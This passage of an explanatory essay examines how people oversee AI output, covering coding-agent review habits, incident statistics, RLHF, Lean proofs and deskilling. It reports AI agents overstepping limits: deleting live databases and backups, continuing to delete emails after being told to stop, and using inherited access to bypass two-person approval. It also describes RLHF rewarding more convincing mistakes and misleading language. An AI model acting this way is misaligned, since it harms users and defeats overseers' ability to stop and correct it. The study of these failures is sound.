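Professional developers don't read everything either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put much of their effort into the start of a task, when they set limits on what the agent could do, agreed on a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

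They then used shortcuts to review the result. Many checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof the code was right, or skimmed the code for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they often trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

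Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations", because agents produce more than anyone can read. This is a fair defence of skimming a prototype, as several developers knowingly did. The defence is weaker for trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where the reviewer is least likely to notice a mistake. For serious work, one developer read every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code behaved.

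People who use AI for other work give similar reasons. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users for *Looks Fine to Me*. They checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one user said. Some chose to check less and were content with that, because it freed them for other things. Others realised they had stopped checking only after something went wrong.

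A run of good results justifies relaxing only if bad results would have been visible. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this in an experiment in which 36 people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

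Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. In 79% of the cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so these tasks would have looked to them like further evidence that the agent was reliable.

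Most participants checked something. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the automatic checks, but only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 5 of those, people misread it. Some checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for, were often too general to help.

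A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that a single success may be enough to restore trust.

Agents also take actions that leave no trace in the finished work, such as reading a password file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom also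 tended to look less closely at requests for approval.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey relied on self-reports and did not use a representative sample.

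Developers see the risk but don't want constant interruptions. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones. That could work well if the milestones come before important decisions, such as how to fill in a missing column.

### When checking comes too late

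Even an expert who checks carefully can lose control if the agent acts first. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. They separated low-autonomy incidents, in which a person was involved at each step, from high-autonomy incidents, in which the AI took the lead. They use "agent" broadly, so many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots or voice assistants.

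The table turns their counts into shares of the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents. An incident can appear in several rows.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't know it is an AI, or what its role is | 14% | 10% |
| Source of information is unclear | 41% | 17% |
| User can't see what the AI is doing | 4% | 8% |
| User can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 10% | 15% |
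| AI goes beyond what the user asked for | 38% | 38% |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 25% | 16% |
| Problem is visible, but too late to stop it | 1% | 22% |
| Attempt to stop it or hand over to a person fails | 6% | 7% |
| Nobody can undo or repair the damage | 5% | 8% |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 9% | 5% |
| Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 4% | 12% |
| User becomes unhealthily dependent | 11% | 2% |

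All 12 types occurred at both levels, but failures that people noticed too late were far more common when the AI took the lead. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her inbox. The agent kept going after she told it to stop, and it had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

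These shares don't show how often agents fail in use. Newspapers and incident databases over-represent dramatic cases, and companies may never report the errors they catch themselves. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so some of the differences may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. Asking for approval before each risky step is one safeguard, but it can fail. At Amazon, an agent assigned to fix a bug inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

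Instructions can fail too. One company's founder told an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, not to change anything, but it deleted the company's live database. The agent was still able to delete the database, so the instruction worked only if the agent followed it. Blocking deletions before the work began would have protected the data whether or not the founder was watching.

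## Does more capable AI widen the gap?

Whether more capable AI widens the gap between experts and novices depends on how we measure the gap, how much work people delegate, and whether they catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes. A more capable AI makes fewer mistakes, so the ability to catch them should matter less. But people may also give it more work and check its output less.

### The same two people with a better AI

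The hypothetical expert from earlier had a catch rate (q0) of 0.60 and an uptake rate (q1) of 0.95, while the novice had rates of 0.20 and 0.90. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 98% and these rates stay the same. The expert's accuracy becomes 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 94.3%, and the novice's becomes 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 88.6%.

| | AI 80% right, 100 tasks | AI 98% right, 100 tasks | AI 98% right, 1,000 tasks |
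|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's accuracy | 88% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Novice's accuracy | 76% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Gap in accuracy | 12 points | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| AI errors the expert lets through | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| AI errors the novice lets through | 16 | 1.6 | 16 |

The accuracy gap roughly halves, but the novice still misses twice as many AI errors as the expert. If each of them also delegates ten times as many tasks, the number of uncaught errors returns to its original level. The gap would then look narrower to an employer comparing their scores, but unchanged to an insurer paying for every uncaught error.

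With the better AI, the expert's advantage in catching errors accounts for only 0.8 points of the remaining 5.7-point gap. The rest comes from the novice rejecting more right answers. Both the expert and the novice now score below the AI's own 98%, so a novice who accepted every answer would outscore an expert who kept checking in the old way.

People seem to use an AI more when they see it fail less. In *Effects of generative AI errors on user reliance across task difficulty* (2026), 577 people could use a diagram-generating AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. Greater volume can outweigh greater accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency makes 1.5 times as many harmful approvals (3 × 0.5).

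The calculation so far assumes that catch rates stay fixed. If the novice and the expert both stopped checking altogether, each would let through 20 errors in 1,000 tasks, up from 16 for the novice and 8 for the expert. A general decline in checking could therefore narrow the gap by making experts as bad at catching errors as novices. The gap would widen if only novices stopped checking.

### Do people check less when errors are rare?

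People are bad at watching for rare events. The blogger Voss recounts two classic results. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double-length jumps. Their detection rate fell by 10% to 15% within the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe reported that people searching images missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% or more when they were rare.

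Recent research suggests that more capable AI also gives people less reason to check its outputs. *Flow-by-Flow*'s argument about volume concerns the supply of work, while *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) examines the reward for checking it. In its model, people catch more errors when they put in more effort. But as the accuracy formula showed earlier, catching errors adds less to accuracy when the AI is better, so the same effort brings a smaller benefit.

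Suppose that checking a task costs a person $1 worth of effort, and that it raises the expert's catch rate from 0 to 0.60 and the novice's from 0 to 0.20. Checking pays only if a right answer is worth at least this much to them:

| AI accuracy | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 | $25 |
| 98% | $83 | $250 |
| 99% | $167 | $500 |

If a right answer is worth $100, both people should check the 80% AI, only the expert should check the 98% AI, and neither should check the 99% AI. The gap in catch rates would widen and then close as accuracy rises. People don't calculate like this, but the example shows why novices might stop checking sooner than experts.

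*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting people to keep checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had already described a version of this problem, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the "Human-AI Contracting Paradox". An employer might be willing to pay for checking because a rare failure could be ruinous, but an employee has little reason to check if doing so barely changes their bonus.

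Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens when people misjudge how good an AI is. In the model, a worker with limited time chooses between putting more effort into each project and finishing more projects. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a better AI always improves their joint results. If the worker overrates it, they can reduce their effort so much that, over some range, a better AI makes the results worse. If the worker underrates it, results still improve, but more slowly.

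For example, someone who accepts every right answer and catches 60% of errors would score 92% with an AI that is right 80% of the time. If they stopped checking when the AI improved, their score would fall to 90% with an AI that is right 90% of the time, but rise to 98% with one that is right 98% of the time. A modest improvement is therefore riskier than a large one if both lead people to stop checking.

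Other evidence suggests that people rely too little on good systems. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people depend more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, which suggests that people can check less carefully and still favour their own judgement.

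People sometimes become more attentive after noticing an AI error. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that finding a citation to an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it". A better AI gives people fewer of these reminders. People plausibly catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, but none of these studies measured this by showing experts and novices the same AI errors at different error rates.

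### Are the remaining errors harder to catch?

A person's catch rate can fall without any change in how hard they try, if the errors become less obvious. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this with people who used an AI to report illegal online content and had to choose the law that it broke. When the AI suggested a law that was plainly out of scope, people's odds of choosing the right one were about ten times higher than when its suggestion was a near miss. (The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 4 to 28.)

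Suppose people were right 20% of the time after a near miss, and their odds of being right were ten times higher after an obvious error. They would then be right about 72% of the time after an obvious error. If the two kinds of error were equally common, people would catch 46% of errors overall. Removing all the obvious errors would halve the number of errors but cut the catch rate to 20%. In 1,000 tasks that initially had 200 errors, uncaught errors would fall by only about a quarter, from 108 to 80.

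Developers probably fix obvious errors first, because users notice and report them. But the experiment used planted errors, so it can't show how real ones change. If real errors become subtler, experts may at first keep more of their ability to catch them than novices do. Eventually the errors could become too subtle for either group.

More capable systems also produce longer work, in which mistakes are harder to find. If an AI gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, about 10% of its 100-step tasks will contain at least one error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed the long action log of an agent that used a computer to answer questions, and they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident,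 but not meaningfully more accurate.

### Training that rewards convincing mistakes

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce ones that would be rated highly. Raters can't penalise errors they don't notice, so RLHF can reward a model for making its mistakes more convincing as well as for making fewer of them.

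Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a rater approves every right answer and catches 60% of the wrong ones. The rater approves 88% of answers. If the model halves its error rate, approval rises to 94%. If the model makes the same number of errors but the rater catches only half as many of them, approval also rises to 94%. The developer can't tell these changes apart from the approval rate alone.

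*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After training, the share of answers that evaluators gave the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but it doesn't show how many more errors people then miss. Newer training methods may also have different effects.

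Greater capability can also make an AI more persuasive when it is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a 2024 experiment in which judges consulted AI advisers that had to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. The experiment deliberately kept the share of wrong answers fixed, whereas an ordinary chatbot is wrong less often as it becomes more capable.

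### Judging work outside one's field

AI also changes which tasks people attempt. A lawyer can now produce software, and a programmer can draft a contract, but each can check the result only as well as a novice. If the invented expert uses the 98% AI for 1,000 tasks and half of them are outside their field, they let through 12 errors instead of 8. The gap would then exist within one person's work as well as between experts and novices.

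Recchia and colleagues tested whether people without specialist knowledge could evaluate an AI that knew more than they did. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose between two possible answers to each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

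Conversations with the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting all its original answers would have given them 75%. People were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot originally got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so people had little left to catch. In another 40, people got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced together the answer by questioning it in several ways. If a more capable model made a mistake consistently, people would have fewer contradictions to find.

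Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but did not reliably raise their overall accuracy.

The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers guessed first, then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4.

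Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. On average, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. They may have counted any true detail in the answer as support for its conclusion. Offering the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this rise in confidence. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong.

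Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored close to chance. The comparison is weak because this group had only ten people, but it suggests that seeing the AI's answers may have made people's scores more alike without improving the average.

Both models are now very old, and neither experiment included specialists for comparison. Still, the results cast doubt on whether a non-specialist can make up for missing knowledge with 20 minutes of searching. Newer models would probably raise the score a person gets by accepting everything the AI says, which would make it even harder to improve on the AI.

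### Warnings about doubtful answers

Capable AI could narrow the gap if it warned people when it might be wrong. Suppose the 98% AI marks 30 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, including 15 of its 20 errors. If the expert and the novice both refer the marked answers to a specialist, only 5 errors remain for them to catch. The expert misses 2 and the novice misses 4, so the difference between them shrinks from 8 errors to 2.

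A model's low confidence can usefully warn people that it may be wrong, but it doesn't give them the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions on which it had low confidence. When people saw the model's two best answers to these questions, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Where the model was wrong, people still adopted its answer more often than not.

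The effect of a warning also depends on what people see with it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A warning also does nothing about errors the AI makes confidently. If people put in less effort when the AI is confident, as Agarwal and colleagues found, they are least likely to catch these errors.

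### Proofs that a computer can check

Computers can check some work. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians write proofs as a series of steps so small that a computer can verify each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the aim of such proofs is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". A novice who runs Lean gets the same result as a professor, and an eloquent argument doesn't change it.

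In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for almost 30 years. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods existed, but according to the hypothesis, there is a fixed c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

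Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the AI found a method that needs roughly 2^(C·n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any positive constant c, the exponent falls below cn when the puzzle is large enough. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, considered the hypothesis "toast" but had not verified the proof himself.

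Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider made this check and found that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that neither the method in the main text nor the version that achieves the best bound offers any advantage over trying every setting on any puzzle that could fit in a computer's memory. Someone who read only that a computer had verified a faster method might expect better software for scheduling or chip design. Lean can't correct that misunderstanding, because it doesn't assess a theorem's practical use.

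A formal statement can be wrong because it is false or because it is too easy to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a version of Goldbach's conjecture that is too easy. The conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

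Karazoupis required the sum of the two primes minus the target to equal zero, rather than requiring the sum to equal the target. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0. The pair 3 and 3 therefore meets the requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. Lean correctly accepted the proof because the statement was true, but the statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

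OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on October 6, and 290 came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who assumed the code always stated the main theorem would be wrong about 13% of the time. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary. A mathematician who knows Lean could usually spot this kind of mismatch quickly, but most readers couldn't.

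Some statements are hard even for specialists to read. The startup Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the crucial ones. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. The written argument may also differ from the one Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a difference in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof can still be valid, but someone who reads the written proof may be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

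Machine checking still removes a lot of work that people do badly. Three of the OpenAI papers, none of which had Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error. While formalising the classification theorem, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, which human experts had presumably read. But running the check can require a powerful computer. Xena's author ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

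This narrows the gap most where people can state exactly what they want, as in mathematics and some software. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed hidden defects in code that had passed all its automatic checks, which shows how much depends on stating requirements exactly. Nobody can formally state what makes a diagnosis kind or a business plan wise, so for much everyday work people still have to judge the output themselves.

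### When AI surpasses the experts

The gap could also close if experts can no longer improve on the AI's answers. As calculated earlier, an expert who is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should not defer to an AI that is right on 80%. But if the AI is right on 98% and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right and the expert wrong is 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, while the chance that the expert is right and the AI wrong is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. When they disagree, the AI is therefore more than five times as likely as the expert to be right.

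An expert who has no further evidence should therefore defer, just like the novice. Both would score 98%, and neither would catch any of the 20 errors in 1,000 answers. Expertise could still help if the expert noticed a specific sign of error. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the earlier rule for overruling an AI requires that sign to be at least 49 times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one, compared with at least four times for the 80% AI.

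Some of the past success of human-AI teams may have come from people having knowledge that the AI lacked. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot did worse. This suggests that many succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't, rather than by questioning the chatbot's answers. That strategy stops working once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can. If relying on AI also weakens experts' skills, that point could come sooner.

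Experts can still check AI outputs in mathematics. Within days of OpenAI using AI to refute a hypothesis that had underpinned computer science for nearly 30 years, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted simpler proofs. But Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, called the first version that OpenAI sent completely unreadable (许, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 2026). Outside experts had to prepare a clearer version before the announcement.

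Experts depended on each other's checking long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted that others had read them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Trusting a colleague's proof and trusting Lean are both forms of epistemic dependence, but Lean can verify an argument that no person has followed.

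Checking every step doesn't guarantee understanding either. As a student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours verifying a difficult proof line by line, but had nothing to say when a supervisor asked for the intuition behind it. If computers check everything in a field, all its experts could end up in that position. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to lead the work of making sense of them. OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each of the October 6 results. The experts studying the refutation are planning to meet online before the end of the year and in person in 2027.

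## Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check it?

Relying on AI can leave people worse at a task when they later do it alone, mainly if they copied the AI's answers instead of working them out themselves. Checking an answer often takes the same skills as producing it, so these people may also become worse at catching the AI's errors, but very few studies have measured this.

### The proposed loop

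*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who keep delegating work to agents lose the skills they need to oversee them. If people with weaker skills then delegate more, their skills weaken further. Delegating more can even be sensible at that point, since a novice who can't tell good advice from bad does best by deferring.

Such a loop could reduce a person's skill without eliminating it. Suppose their catch rate falls by 10 percentage points, and the extra reliance that follows lowers it by another 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total loss would approach 20 points. If each loss instead led to another at least as large, the catch rate would fall to zero. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

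Some skills matter more than others for checking AI output. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested programmers on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts. They left out writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a quick search.

Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill a person once had. Teachers can detect it by comparing new test results with old ones, and can treat it by resuming practice. Someone who never acquired the skill has no earlier results, so an employer may not notice that anything is missing.

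### Practising with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a GPT-4 tutor that guided them through the problems, and the rest without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. The table compares each AI group with the group that practised without AI.

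| | Practice scores | Exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Guided tutor | +127% | No significant difference |

Students with the guided tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam. Practice scores are therefore a poor guide to what students can do alone, even when the AI does no harm. The Hechinger Report notes that students often asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answer, and that the chatbot's mistakes may also have lowered their exam scores.

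A much shorter exposure can have a similar effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for a series of problems, then removed it without warning after roughly ten minutes. Everyone then tried three more problems alone and could skip any of them. "Control" in the table means people who never had the AI.

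| Experiment | People | Solved, control | Solved, after AI | Skipped, control | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they screened people before anyone had help, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

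Giving up explains only part of the drop. Of the problems they attempted, people who had lost the AI solved about 71%, 79% and 83% in the three experiments, compared with 83%, 83% and 90% in the control groups.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This fits the idea that copying answers lowers later performance, but people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people who had access but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Since both groups had worked unaided, the non-users were probably already better at fractions or more motivated, although the groups' scores on a short pretest did not differ significantly.

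Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel harder, so each use makes the next more tempting. That would complete the loop, but they didn't test it. They also tested people immediately afterwards, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so the loss might last only minutes, or shrink when people have a reason to try.

### Learning to find faults

Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured skills closer to those that checking requires. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults.

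The AI group didn't finish significantly faster either, because some people spent a long time writing questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how the library fails. The researchers had told everyone to work as fast as possible, so people trying to learn might have used the assistant differently.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

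| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
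| Kept asking it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The lowest scorers had left the checking to the AI. They may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling, and the groups were tiny, so the ranking is only suggestive. The overall difference in scores between people with and without AI is stronger evidence because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random. It shows people failing to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had.

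Only one of these studies repeatedly measured how well people caught errors over several weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) spent a month testing how well 67 people could tell real news items from fake ones. In each session, people judged some items, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. Discussion raised accuracy by 21% on average. But accuracy on the new items people judged alone fell by 15.3% between the first session and the last, mainly because they missed more fakes.

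Accuracy before each discussion did not change significantly. A lasting loss of skill should have lowered this accuracy too, so the later drop may reflect tiredness, or a habit of waiting for the chatbot that wears off between sessions. The study had no comparison group without AI. The researchers had also removed beforehand the items that the AI misjudged, so people practised spotting fake news more than spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

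### Doctors who stop using AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a Polish study of 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths, but used it for only some patients. In examinations without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

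The study compared two periods instead of randomly chosen groups, and did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The share of male patients rose from 38% to 45%, but this should have raised the detection rate, because men tend to have more adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is close to the 21% fall in the main measure, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. However, the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more, barely changed.

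A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
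|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of skill may fade when people go back to working without it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

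These studies are directly relevant to one kind of checking, because a doctor has to find a growth unaided when the AI misses it. Sánchez concludes that the clinical evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the losses in this ability are.

### People who keep what they learned

Using AI can also build skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose software suggested replies during live conversations. With these suggestions, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and inexperienced workers gained most. During outages, workers who had used the AI kept some of their gains. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like their stronger colleagues.

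The study covered one kind of work at one company, and people who resolve issues quickly may still miss bad suggestions. Still, it shows that help from AI doesn't always replace learning.

Some doctors seem to benefit too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations on their own, although the study was retrospective and included only six people. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after clinics introduced AI. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years anyway. Those who already found many adenomas learned faster, while those who found few showed no significant change.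 If AI contributed to this, it may have widened the gap between them.

Tsipursky suggests that support workers learned because they revised the AI's suggestions and saw how customers reacted, while students who copied a solution skipped the practice. The two cases differ in who did the reasoning and in whether feedback could reveal a bad suggestion.

The first has some experimental support. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanation when it came without a recommendation and they had to draw the conclusion themselves. When they decided first and then saw both a recommendation and an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right.

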